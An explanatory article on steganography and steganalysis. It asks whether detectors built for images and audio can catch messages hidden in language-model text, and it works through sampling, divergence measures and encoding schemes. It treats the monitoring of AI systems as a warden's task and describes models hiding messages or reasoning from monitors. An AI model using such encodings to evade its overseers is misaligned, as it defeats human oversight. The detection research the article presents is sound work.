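# Can classical steganalysis detect hidden messages in text written by language models?

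## What would a detector have to find in text written by a language model?

Steganography hides a message inside something innocent-looking, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a page of prose. Steganalysis tries to detect such messages. Most steganalysis was developed for media files, where the hider slightly changes an existing picture or recording. A language model writes new text, so there is no original for the hider to alter or for the analyst to compare with the text.

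Encryption makes a message unreadable to outsiders but leaves it obvious that a secret exists. Watermarking adds a mark that shows where a work came from. The mark has to survive copying and editing, whether or not people know it is there.

### The prisoners and the warden

The standard setting for steganography is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters only if he can read them in full and they look harmless, so they have to hide their plans in letters about something else. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern version in which the sender and receiver share a secret key, and the warden blocks the exchange if anything looks suspicious.

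An ordinary letter is a covertext, and a letter with a hidden message is a stegotext. The payload is the number of hidden bits. Simmons's warden is active because he also hoped to fool the prisoners with forged or altered letters. A passive warden only reads the letters, and Yan and colleagues define steganalysis as a passive warden's task.

The same roles apply when a company monitors an AI system, with the model as the sender and the monitoring software as the warden. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) study this arrangement in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* and call the warden an auditor.

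### How a language model picks its words

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's simplified example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". These probabilities are the token distribution. To write, the software draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the next distribution assigns 0.77 to "the" and 0.17 to "your".

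Operators draw tokens at random because greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, produces bland, repetitive text that is the same every time for a given prompt. But they don't draw from the raw distribution. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many that some would turn up often enough to spoil sentences, so operators reshape the distribution before the draw.

The commonest tool is temperature. The model first gives each token a raw score u, and the software divides the scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities:

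p(token) = exp(u/T) / sum of exp(u/T) over all tokens

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely word, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Jurafsky and Martin work through their four-word example at several temperatures. The last column below adds the entropy of each row, calculated from the same raw scores.

| Temperature | all | the | your | that | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
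| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 2.00 |

Two other tools remove the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p. With p at 0.9, "that" drops out of the example, because the other three words already make up 0.92. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that software offering this setting therefore usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding.

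Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how unpredictable the draw of the next token is. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. At temperature 1, the choice after "So long and thanks for" has 1.75 bits of entropy, while the choice one word later, after "all", has only about 1.0. Entropy varies like this throughout a text and is close to zero wherever the next token is nearly forced.

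### Where a message fits

A language model could continue "So long and thanks for" with "your" or "all". Both are fine English, so a reader has no reason to object to either. Ordinarily a random number determines which word the model writes, but someone hiding a message can use the message's bits to choose instead.

In the crudest code, the hider labels the four words 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the next two bits of the message pick the word. A sensible hider encrypts the message first, which makes its bits look random, so over many messages each word comes up a quarter of the time. Ordinary sampling would produce "all" 44 per cent of the time and "that" 8 per cent. Each sentence still reads well, so a detector has to find choices like these, which are plausible individually but come up too often or too rarely.

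The crude code also shows why entropy matters to both sides. The receiver has to recover the message from the words alone, so the words must be at least as unpredictable as the message. If the words also keep their ordinary frequencies, the payload can't exceed the entropy, which averages 1.75 bits for this choice. The crude code hides 2 bits, so it has to change the frequencies. Current models leave less room than this example because their predictions tend to be sharp. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) treats this low entropy as the basic limit on payload in model-written text.

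### Who does the hiding

Three rather different situations go by the name of steganography in language models, and evidence about one doesn't automatically carry over to another.

One method is steered sampling, in which a program outside the model uses the message to choose each token from the model's distribution. The model only supplies the probabilities. *HiTMS* (2026) describes the usual decoding procedure, in which the receiver has the same model and prompt, along with the key, recomputes the distribution at every position, and works out which bits would have led to the token that appears. *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2026) addresses this case, the one in which a hider can aim to match the model's ordinary output exactly.

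In hidden messaging, someone trains or prompts the model to work a given piece of information into its text, and the model hides it through its own computation, without an outside program. The token distribution then changes with the message. A warden who runs the altered model to learn what is normal for it may already be observing the altered behaviour.

Hidden reasoning takes place in the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many models write before their final answer. Developers read these traces, or have software read them, to catch misbehaviour early. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) defines steganographic reasoning as using the trace to reason about one topic while the text appears to be about another. The model is its own receiver, and it has to use what it has hidden to reach the next step, not just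 pass on a known fact. Schulz and colleagues found this much harder for models to learn than hidden messaging, and as of September 2026 they knew of no production model that did it.

They also distinguish it from encoded reasoning, in which a model reasons in an illegible form without disguising it as ordinary text. But Anwar and colleagues, for example, use "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning interchangeably, so two papers can use the same term for different behaviour.

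### Telling two distributions apart

Let P be the distribution of innocent texts and Q the distribution of stegotexts. The warden receives one text and must decide which distribution it came from. He doesn't have the key, so for him Q is an average over all the keys and messages the sender might have used. Yan and colleagues describe the detector as a function that scores each text and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

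A coin toss can illustrate how well the best possible detector can do. Suppose P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Someone picks one with equal odds, tosses it once and shows the detector the result. The best rule is to guess "biased" on heads and "fair" on tails. This is right 60 per cent of the time when the coin is biased and 50 per cent when it is fair, for an average of 55 per cent.

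The general rule works the same way. A detector amounts to a set A of outcomes that it flags. With equal odds its accuracy is half of Q(A) plus half of 1 − P(A), or 1/2 + (Q(A) − P(A))/2. The largest value that Q(A) − P(A) can reach, over all possible sets A, is the total variation between the two distributions, TV for short. So

best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

For finitely many outcomes, TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It is 0.1 for the coins, which gives the 55 per cent. It is 0.27 for the crude two-bit code, so a warden who knows both distributions and sees only that one word can be right 63.5 per cent of the time.

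A single toss is weak evidence, but evidence accumulates. After 10 tosses of the same coin the best accuracy is about 63 per cent, and after 100 it is about 84. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the speed of that accumulation:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

It is the average evidence, in bits, that one sample from P gives for P over Q. Each bit doubles the odds. The coins give about 0.03 bits a toss, so a hundred tosses yield roughly 3 bits, or odds of about eight to one. The crude code gives 0.25 bits a word, which is the difference between its 2-bit payload and the 1.75 bits of entropy. Twenty such word choices would give 5 bits, or odds of 32 to one. The order of the two distributions matters (swapping them in the word example gives 0.29 bits), and the divergence is zero only when they are identical.

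Pinsker's inequality links the two measures. TV is at most the square root of 0.35 × D, with D in bits, so a small divergence limits every possible detector, including those not yet invented. For a single toss, this bound is 0.101 and the true TV is 0.1. In real text each token depends on the ones before it, but the divergences at each step, averaged over the preceding text, still add up to the divergence for the whole text. This is why the literature often reports KL divergence per token.

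All these figures assume that the warden knows P and Q exactly. A real warden has to estimate both, and P is easier to get wrong. In the four-word example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 shifts the distribution by a TV of about 0.15 even when there is no hidden message, which is more than half the shift the crude code causes. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) treats temperature, top-k and top-p as adapters that turn a model's raw distribution into another one. Text without a message follows the adapted distribution, so a warden who compares it with the raw one will find a real difference and may mistake it for evidence of a message.

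The warden therefore needs a reference distribution, the right P for the text he is examining. For steered sampling, he may be able to get it by running the same model with the same prompt and settings. For reasoning traces, Anwar and colleagues argue that the requirement is circular, because he would already need a working detector to collect traces known to contain no hidden messages.

### False alarms and scores

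Accuracy at equal odds combines two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent texts that a detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of stegotexts that it fails to flag. With 100 tosses, the most accurate rule flags a coin as biased at 56 heads or more. This rule wrongly flags about 14 per cent of fair coins and misses about 18 per cent of biased ones. Raising the threshold to 63 heads brings the false-positive rate below 1 per cent, but the rule then catches only about 30 per cent of biased coins.

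Researchers often want a single number that doesn't depend on the detector's threshold, and they usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen stegotext scores higher than a randomly chosen covertext, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Counting heads over 100 tosses has a high AUROC, about 0.92, but depending on the threshold, it either flags one fair coin in seven or misses most of the biased ones.

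### Detecting, extracting and destroying

A warden can detect a message without being able to read it. Reading it is usually harder, since the hider has normally encrypted the payload, and without the key even the right bits look like noise. A receiver with the key can also read a message that no outsider could detect, because he knows from the key which choices to look at and what they stand for.

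An active warden has a third option, which is to rewrite the text. Changing a few words can destroy a hidden message that depends on exact wording, even if the warden doesn't know whether there is one. A twentieth-century postal censor changed a telegram's "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient gave the code away by replying to ask whether father was dead or deceased. A warden who paraphrases everything alters many innocent texts and normally gets no such hint about which texts carried a message.

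## How does steganalysis find hidden data in images and audio?

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. In an 8-bit greyscale image, each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and nobody can see a change of one unit. Even a modest picture therefore has hundreds of thousands of places to store a bit. But hiding a message changes some of these numbers, and steganalysts look for the statistical effects of those changes.

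### Overwriting the last bit

The simplest way to hide data in an image, LSB replacement, overwrites each pixel's least significant bit (the last digit of its value in binary) with a bit of the message. In binary, 100 is 01100100 and 101 is 01100101. Storing a 1 in a pixel with the value 100 raises it to 101, and storing a 0 leaves it unchanged. A pixel at 101 can drop to 100 but cannot rise to 102. The 256 possible values therefore form 128 pairs, and a pixel's value can only change to the other value in its pair.

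An encrypted message contains about as many ones as zeros. If the hider fills every pixel, each pair ends up split roughly evenly, whatever the split was before. For a message that uses a fraction q of the pixels, lecture slides by Pak (2013) give the expected result:

new count of an even value = (1 − q/2) × its old count + (q/2) × the old count of its odd partner

The total for the pair stays the same, so the warden can work out from the suspect image alone what a completely filled image would look like, by giving each value half of its pair's total. *Attacks on Steganographic Systems* (Westfeld and Pfitzmann, 2000) turns this into a chi-square test. For each value, the warden squares the difference between the actual count and half the pair's total, then divides by half the total. Chi-square is the sum of the results, and a small sum means the counts within pairs are suspiciously even.

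The table shows made-up counts for six neighbouring values. The middle column gives the expected counts when the message uses half the pixels, and the last column gives the counts when it uses all of them, with some random variation added.

| Pixel value | No message | Half the pixels used | All pixels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 55 | 46 |
| 101 | 40 | 45 | 54 |
| 102 | 90 | 80 | 73 |
| 103 | 50 | 60 | 67 |
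| 104 | 70 | 60 | 52 |
| 105 | 30 | 40 | 48 |
| Chi-square | 31.4 | 7.9 | 1.1 |

Fewer than one in a million full images would produce a chi-square of 31.4 or more, so the image in the first column clearly isn't full. About four in five would produce 1.1 or more, so the image in the last column looks like a full one. In the middle column, the gaps have shrunk by only half, and only about one full image in twenty would show gaps that large. The test therefore weakly suggests that this image is clean, even though half its pixels contain a message.

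The test still works on a partly filled image if the warden knows where the message is, for example in the top rows, because he can test that part separately. If the hider scatters the bits at random, the test works only when the message has nearly as many bits as the image has pixels.

Some hiders tried to evade the chi-square test by skipping certain groups of pixels so that the histogram kept its original shape. Böhme and Westfeld showed in *Exploiting Preserved Statistics for Steganalysis* that the preserved statistics could be used to detect this method. Their detector worked more reliably than the chi-square test does when a hider simply overwrites last bits all over the image.

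### Estimating the size of the message

A histogram records how often each value occurs but not where, so the chi-square test does not take into account that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. Fridrich, Goljan and Du (2001) used that similarity in *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images*. Their method, RS analysis, detects a scattered message and estimates its length.

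The warden divides the image into small groups of neighbouring pixels and measures each group's noise by adding up the differences between adjacent values. The group 100, 100, 101, 101 scores 1. He then flips the last bits of the middle two pixels, which gives 100, 101, 100, 101 and a score of 3. A group is regular (R) if it becomes noisier and singular (S) if it becomes smoother. In an ordinary photograph, regular groups outnumber singular ones because a small disturbance usually adds noise.

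Next he repeats the test with the pairs shifted by one, so that 99 swaps with 100 and 101 with 102. In a photograph with no hidden message, neither pairing is special, so the two counts are about the same. LSB replacement, however, changes pixel values only within the first set of pairs. As the message gets longer, the surplus of regular groups under the first pairing shrinks towards zero, while the surplus under the shifted pairing grows.

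To estimate the length of the message, the warden measures both surpluses in the suspect image, flips the last bit of every pixel value and measures them again. Fridrich and colleagues found that the counts follow nearly straight lines under one pairing and simple curves under the other, so the warden can extend them backwards to the point where the two pairings agree. That point corresponds to the image without a message, and the distance back to it gives the message's length.

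In 331 unaltered greyscale images, the estimates varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Fridrich and colleagues then used three existing programs to fill 5 per cent of a colour photograph's capacity with hidden data. About half of the message bits match the bits they replace, so roughly 2.45 per cent of the pixels should have changed in each colour channel. The estimates ranged from 2.41 to 2.85 per cent. They were less accurate for a noisier scanned photograph, which appeared to have about 2.5 per cent of its pixels changed before any data was hidden in it. When about 10 per cent had actually been changed, the estimates ranged from 10.3 to 13.8 per cent. For high-quality images, the researchers judged that the method would miss messages below 0.005 bits per pixel. In a one-megapixel image, that is 5,000 bits, or about 600 characters of plain text.

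Sample-pair analysis, a related method, tracks how LSB replacement moves pairs of neighbouring values between categories. It treats the file as a series of samples, so it also works on audio.

Both methods work because LSB replacement raises only even values and lowers only odd ones. A hider can avoid this with LSB matching, which randomly adds or subtracts one whenever a pixel's last bit differs from the message bit, so a 100 may become 99 or 101. The receiver reads the same last bit either way, but values no longer change only within fixed pairs such as 100 and 101.

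LSB matching still adds a little noise to the image, which slightly smooths its histogram, but the warden doesn't know how smooth the histogram was originally. *Steganalysis of LSB Matching in Grayscale Images* (Ker, 2005) uses a shrunken copy of the suspect image as a substitute for the missing original. Shrinking the image averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels much of the added noise but keeps the general character of the picture, so the copy shows roughly what to expect from the full-size image if nothing is hidden in it. Steganalysts call this calibration. Using calibration and a second technique that counts pairs of adjacent values, Ker's detectors were far more reliable on greyscale images than earlier ones.

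### Hiding in texture

Both LSB methods treat all pixels alike, although a change in a clear blue sky is much easier to detect than one in grass or gravel. Modern hiding methods are adaptive. They assign a penalty to changing each pixel, low where the picture is hard to predict and high where it is smooth, and look for the set of changes that carries the message with the lowest total penalty.

In *Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain*, Holub, Fridrich and Denemark (2014) describe a widely used way to set the costs, UNIWARD. It runs filters over the image that measure local variation in the horizontal, vertical and diagonal directions. If W is a filter's output before a change and W′ its output afterwards, the cost of the change is

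sum of |W − W′| / (σ + |W|) over all filters and positions

where σ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A change is cheap where the picture varies strongly in every direction. Along a clean edge the picture varies across the edge but not along it, so at least one |W| is small and the cost is high. S-UNIWARD is the version for uncompressed images, and J-UNIWARD the one for JPEG files.

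The hider then needs a way to use the pixels where changes are hardest to detect without telling the receiver which ones they are. Suppose he wants to store two bits in three pixels whose last bits are a, b and c. The receiver adds a and c and takes the first message bit to be 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd, then gets the second bit from b and c in the same way. The hider flips a if only the first message bit is wrong, b if only the second is wrong, and c if both are wrong. He never needs more than one change and averages three-quarters of a change, whereas overwriting the last bits of two pixels takes one change on average.

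Syndrome-trellis codes extend this trick to the whole image. Many different sets of changes would give the receiver the same message, and the code efficiently finds the set with the least total distortion. The receiver only does the sums, so he doesn't need to know how much distortion was assigned to each change. According to Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, nearly all current image steganography either minimises such distortion or uses a statistical model of the image to minimise detectability.

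### Rich models

No single statistic reveals adaptive hiding, so steganalysts began collecting thousands of weak ones. *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images* (Fridrich and Kodovský, 2012) set out this approach. To remove the picture, the detector first predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the error, called the noise residual. In the simplest case, the prediction is the value of the next pixel. The residuals of a sky and a face are much more alike than their pixels, and a change of one unit is no longer tiny compared with the values around it.

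For each of many predictors, the detector rounds the residuals to a few values and counts how often each combination of values occurs among neighbouring pixels. Holub and colleagues used a version with 39 groups of these counts at three levels of rounding, for a total of 34,671 numbers per image.

A classifier then learns which patterns in those numbers indicate a message. This is usually an ensemble of many simple classifiers, each of which uses part of the data and votes on the result. According to Binghamton University, whose researchers developed much of this software, ensembles handle large numbers of features and training images much better than the support vector machines steganalysts used before, with about the same accuracy.

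Researchers usually report the detection error, which is the average of the false-positive rate and the miss rate at the best threshold. Guessing gives an error of 50 per cent. Many test on BOSSbase, a set of 10,000 greyscale photographs named after BOSS, a 2010–2011 competition to detect the adaptive method HUGO at 0.4 bits per pixel. The winning team misclassified about 20 per cent of the test images. Rich models with an ensemble later cut the error to 13 per cent at the same payload, according to *Steganalysis via a Convolutional Neural Network using Large Convolution Filters* (2016).

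S-UNIWARD brought the detection error back up. Holub and colleagues measured 19.8 per cent on BOSSbase at 0.4 bits per pixel, which is about 13 kilobytes of hidden data in a 512 × 512 image. Smaller payloads are much harder to detect. *Steganalysis via a Convolutional Neural Network using Large Convolution Filters* reports that the best feature-based methods had an error of 13 per cent on J-UNIWARD at a payload of 0.4, and 43 per cent at 0.1, which is not far from guessing.

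Adaptive hiding is also vulnerable because a warden can estimate roughly where the changes are likely to be. Those places depend on the visible picture, which the hidden message hardly alters. An early version of S-UNIWARD used an extremely small σ, which produced alternating streaks of pixels that were likely and unlikely to be changed. Holub and colleagues compared the noise in these streaks using only 63 statistics, and their error was 2 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the full rich model on the same images. Raising σ to 1 removed the streaks. The error with the 63 statistics then rose to 45 per cent, little better than guessing, while the rich model's error stayed about the same. *Selection-channel-aware rich model for Steganalysis of digital images* applies the idea more generally, and even imprecise knowledge of where changes were likely improved detection of three adaptive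 methods.

### Deep networks

People choose the statistics in a rich model, while a deep network learns its own from images with and without a message. Early steganalysis networks still used filters from rich models, and SRNet was the first to learn everything from random starting values, as Butora and Fridrich explain in *Detection of Diversified Stego Sources with CNNs*.

SRNet differs from an ordinary image-recognition network mainly in its first layers. Networks that recognise objects average neighbouring values early on, because an object's outline matters more than its fine detail. In steganalysis, averaging would wipe out the faint noise that the detector needs, so SRNet's first eight layers do no averaging and learn to extract noise residuals. Later layers condense the result to 512 numbers, which a simple classifier uses to decide whether the image contains a message. Each photograph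 in a training batch appears both with and without a message, which helps the network learn what hiding changes and ignore the photograph's content.

The original SRNet paper reported an accuracy of 89.77 per cent, and *Pytorch implementation of SRNet*, an independent version of the network, reached 89.43 per cent on S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel. That is an error of a little over 10 per cent, about half the rich model's. The comparison is rough because SRNet's images were smaller, at 256 × 256 pixels, but it probably understates the improvement, since smaller images contain less evidence. At 0.2 bits per pixel, the survey *Stegomalware* (2021) lists SRNet errors of 16 to 23 per cent, depending on the hiding method.

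Later detectors from ALASKA II, a public competition on the website Kaggle, significantly outperformed SRNet, according to Yousfi (2022) in *Deep Learning for Image Steganography and Steganalysis*. These detectors were networks first trained to recognise everyday objects and then trained further on steganalysis. Yousfi also investigated why networks beat rich models. A rich model adds up statistics over the whole image, while a network can react to a few small spots where hiding has left something unusual. However, Yousfi found that networks did worse than rich models on some kinds of JPEG file.

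Yousfi plots the performance of one detector with an average error of 17.5 per cent. But if the warden lets it flag only 5 per cent of innocent images, it misses 36 per cent of the images that contain a message. If he settles for catching half of the images with messages, it flags just under 2 per cent of innocent ones.

Hiders can still evade detection by using small payloads. In *Cover-Parameterised Multichannel Hybrid Steganography*, Omego and Bosy (2025) tested a new adaptive method against a rich model and two networks older than SRNet. The detectors did barely better than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.54 at 0.1 bits per pixel and between 0.54 and 0.57 at 0.2. Newer networks might have done better, but Butora and Fridrich agree that nobody can reliably detect modern adaptive hiding in a single image if the payload is small enough.

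### Messages in sound

An uncompressed sound recording is also a list of numbers, so hiders can overwrite the last bits of those numbers and wardens can use sample-pair analysis to catch them. Compressed formats such as MP3 offer other hiding places. An MP3 encoder cuts the sound into short blocks and, for each one, searches for a level of detail that fits the space available. The program MP3Stego continues that search until the length of the compressed block is odd or even, whichever the next bit of the message requires.

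Listeners hear nothing odd in a file made with MP3Stego, but hiding a message changes the encoder's block sizes, which are normally set for other reasons. Westfeld, in *Detecting Low Embedding Rates*, analysed these sizes and detected a payload of 0.001 per cent, or about 50 bytes in a five-megabyte file. MP3Stego hides far less than adaptive image methods do, but it disturbs a quantity that is easy to measure. A small payload therefore protects a hider only if the method has no such side effect.

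Methods for hiding and detecting data in JPEG images developed similarly. The hiding programs that followed Jsteg, an early tool that used LSB replacement, all evaded the chi-square test. Kwangsoo Lee and colleagues point out that detectors with 274 or 324 features could still detect them.

### When the training images don't match

Most of these experiments train and test the detector on images from the same collection, with the same hiding method and payload. Real wardens can rarely match their training data this closely to the images they inspect. Cameras differ in their noise, and software that sharpens, resizes or compresses a photograph changes its residuals, sometimes by more than a hidden message does. Detectors lose accuracy on material from a source they weren't trained on, a problem steganalysts call cover-source mismatch.

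Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023) measured a mild case in *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*. They cropped the same photographs to several sizes, processed them identically and adjusted the payloads so that hidden data was about equally hard to detect at each size. A network trained and tested on 1,024 × 1,024 images was right 69.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 60.9 per cent on 256 × 256 images, although a network trained on that size reached 69.5 per cent.

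Mismatch can also change the kind of mistake a detector makes. Another network tested by Planolles and colleagues, trained on 512 × 512 images, wrongly flagged 29 per cent of images with no hidden message at the smaller size but 16 per cent at the larger one, where it missed more messages instead. Moving the decision threshold didn't restore the lost accuracy of two other networks. Training on a mixture of sizes reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

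An unfamiliar hiding method can reduce a detector's accuracy more than an unfamiliar image can. Butora and Fridrich trained SRNet on five methods at 0.4 bits per pixel and then tested it on HUGO, which wasn't among them. It missed 56 per cent of the messages, while a detector trained on HUGO would have missed about 12 per cent at the same false-positive rate. Networks trained on three adaptive methods missed between 17 and 55 per cent of images made with plain LSB matching, a crude method that a detector almost never misses when trained on it.

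A detector trained on one hiding method is more likely to work on another if the two methods are similar. In *Improving Blind Steganalysis in Spatial Domain*, Couchot, Couturier and Salomon (2016) combined a rich model with a neural network and trained both only on MiPOD, an adaptive method. At 0.4 bits per pixel, the error was 16 per cent on MiPOD, 16 per cent on S-UNIWARD and 17 per cent on HILL, another adaptive method. All three methods make their changes in much the same places, which is probably why the training carried over.

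### The conditions behind these results

Detection in images and audio depends on four conditions:

1. The hider alters an existing file. Noise residuals and calibration both work because the changes sit on top of a picture that follows its own regularities.
2. The hider doesn't know the exact distribution of innocent files. Barni and colleagues note that a hider who did know it could generate new images directly from the message, with nothing for a detector to find. Nobody has a complete statistical model of photographs, so practical methods always leave some difference.
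3. The warden has examples from a similar source, or can make a substitute from the suspect file, as Ker did.
4. The payload isn't tiny for the method in use. The limit also depends on how much the hider sends in total, because, by the square root law, the safe payload grows more slowly than the amount of material that carries it.

A language model removes the first condition and can remove the second, because a hider who runs the model can read the exact probability of every token. The third condition is easier to meet if the warden can run the same model. Payload size still matters whenever the hiding method distorts the model's probabilities.

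## How are bits hidden in a model's word choices, and what trace does each method leave?

Some methods still hide a message by slightly changing an existing text, as one might alter a photograph. Others have a language model write a new text and use the message to guide its word choices. The second approach hides far more data, and its traces range from obvious to almost nonexistent.

### Editing an existing text

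One way to hide a message by editing a text is to insert zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, or to replace letters with look-alikes, such as a Latin a with a Cyrillic one. Readers are unlikely to notice either change. But Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, gives every character its own number, so a short program that lists those numbers finds the changes at once. English prose has little use for zero-width characters and almost none for a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word, so even a few are suspicious. Yan and colleagues point out that copying and pasting the text or converting the document can destroy the message.

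Replacing words with synonyms leaves a trace much like that of LSB replacement in images. Suppose "big" stores a 0 and "large" stores a 1, and writers ordinarily choose "big" 70 per cent of the time. If the message is encrypted, the stegotext uses the two words about equally often. In 50 choices, the warden expects to see "big" about 35 times but sees it about 25 times, a gap of three standard deviations. Some methods keep the word frequencies normal, but a substitute can still sound wrong in its sentence, as in "my large sister".

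Few words have a good substitute, so editing existing text can hide very few bits. In *Generating Steganographic Text with LSTMs*, Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki (2017) put the capacity of the best earlier system for Twitter at 2.8 bits per tweet. Their system, which writes new tweets with a language model, hides about 32 bits per tweet.

### Fixed bins

Fang and colleagues split the model's whole vocabulary at random into bins of equal size, and the sender and receiver share the split as their key. With eight bins, each stands for three bits. At every position, the next three bits of the message determine the bin, and the model writes its most probable word from that bin.

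The damage is worst where the next word is almost certain. Dai and Cai (2019), in *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text*, give the example "It is on top", after which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "of" by far the highest probability. That word is in only one of the eight bins, so the hider can write it only one time in eight and must otherwise use a word that reads oddly.

Fang and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprise per word in bits. Real tweets had a perplexity of 135 under the ordinary model and 833 under the model restricted to eight bins. This sixfold rise equals 2.6 more bits of surprise per word, and eight bins could add at most 3. Putting the ten most common tokens in every bin lowered the perplexity to 477, but those tokens carry no message, so the payload fell from 3 bits per word to 1.5.

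Dai and Cai worked out the KL divergence for a gentler version, in which the hider draws a word from the chosen bin at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. With 2ᵏ bins, it is

D = k − H(B)

where H(B) is the entropy of the bin that the model's ordinary next word would fall into. If each of the eight bins holds an eighth of the probability, H(B) is 3 bits and the divergence is zero. If one bin holds nearly all of it, the divergence is close to 3. Over 2,000 tokens from the smallest GPT-2, the average was 0.7 bits per token, with a cluster of positions near the maximum. At that rate, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits a detector at all by the tenth token.

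### Huffman coding

Random bins don't depend on how likely each word is. *RNN-Stega*, by Yang, Guo and colleagues, instead builds a new code at every position from the model's probabilities. It uses Huffman coding, a standard compression method that gives more common symbols shorter codes.

If tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Huffman coding first joins B and C, the two least probable, and then joins that pair to A. This gives A, B and C the codes 0, 10 and 11. The hider reads bits from the message until they match a code, then writes the token with that code. Each bit of an encrypted message is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so A still appears with probability 0.5, but B and C now each appear with probability 0.25.

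| Token | Model's probability | Code | Probability with a message | Evidence for a message (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 10 | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| C | 0.2 | 11 | 0.25 | +0.32 |

The last column is log₂ of the fourth column divided by the second. Averaged over ordinary text, with the sign reversed, it gives the KL divergence:

D = 0.3 × 0.263 − 0.2 × 0.322 = 0.0145 bits per token

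The same figure comes from subtracting the entropy, 1.4855 bits, from the payload, which averages 1.5 bits.

Suppose every token in a text involves this same choice, the tokens are independent, and the warden knows both distributions. He adds up the evidence over the whole text. After 100 tokens, the total averages about −1.5 bits for a covertext and +1.5 bits for a stegotext. The standard deviation is about 2 bits in both cases, so the two ranges overlap a good deal.

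By the normal approximation, the threshold at which the false-positive rate equals the miss rate lies z standard deviations from each average, where

z = √n × (0.0145 + 0.0147) / (0.203 + 0.207) ≈ 0.071 × √n

Here n is the number of tokens. The numerator is the difference in average evidence per token between the two cases, and the denominator is the sum of the two per-token standard deviations.

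| Tokens | Hidden bits | z | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 0.71 | 24% |
| 500 | 750 | 1.59 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 2.25 | 1.2% |

Huffman coding does well in the example because 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 happen to be close to probabilities it can produce. A code of r bits gives its token a probability of 1/2ʳ, so the only possible values are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. If one token has a probability of 0.95 and a single alternative has the other 0.05, Huffman coding gives each a half. The divergence at that one position is 0.71 bits, as much as the total for 49 tokens of the example. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) includes a case in which the model gives "coli" a probability close to 1 as the next token, but Huffman coding repeatedly selects a different token.

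Real text has many such positions. Dai and Cai found an average divergence of 0.12 bits per token for Huffman coding on the same 2,000 tokens. That is far lower than for bins but eight times the figure in the example, and some values again clustered near the maximum of 1 bit. They proposed a variant, patient-Huffman, that hides bits only where the code fits the model's probabilities well and samples normally elsewhere, so it leaves a weaker trace but carries fewer hidden bits.

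### Arithmetic coding

Huffman coding has to round every probability because each token carries a whole number of bits. Arithmetic coding, another compression method, lets a token carry a fraction of a bit. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) used it with a medium-sized GPT-2.

The hider reads the encrypted message as a binary fraction between 0 and 1 and divides the line from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In the three-token example, A gets the stretch from 0 to 0.5, B gets 0.5 to 0.8, and C gets the rest. A message that begins 10101 is a number between about 0.656 and 0.688, so the first token is B. The hider then divides B's stretch in the same proportions. The number falls in B's share again, from 0.65 to 0.74, so the second token is also B. The receiver sees B twice, works out the same range and knows that the message begins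 101. Each further token narrows the range.

An encrypted message is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, so it falls in B's stretch 30 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the model would choose B without a hidden message. With GPT-2's unmodified distribution, Ziegler and colleagues measured a KL divergence of less than a ten-millionth of a bit.

The tiny remainder comes from rounding. Yan and Murawaki give an example for range coding, a close relative, in which the message is 16 bits long and the first token has a probability of 0.65. Of the 65,536 possible messages, 42,599 lead to that token, so its actual probability is 0.650009. The error grows as the range narrows. Once only four possible messages remain, every probability must be a multiple of a quarter.

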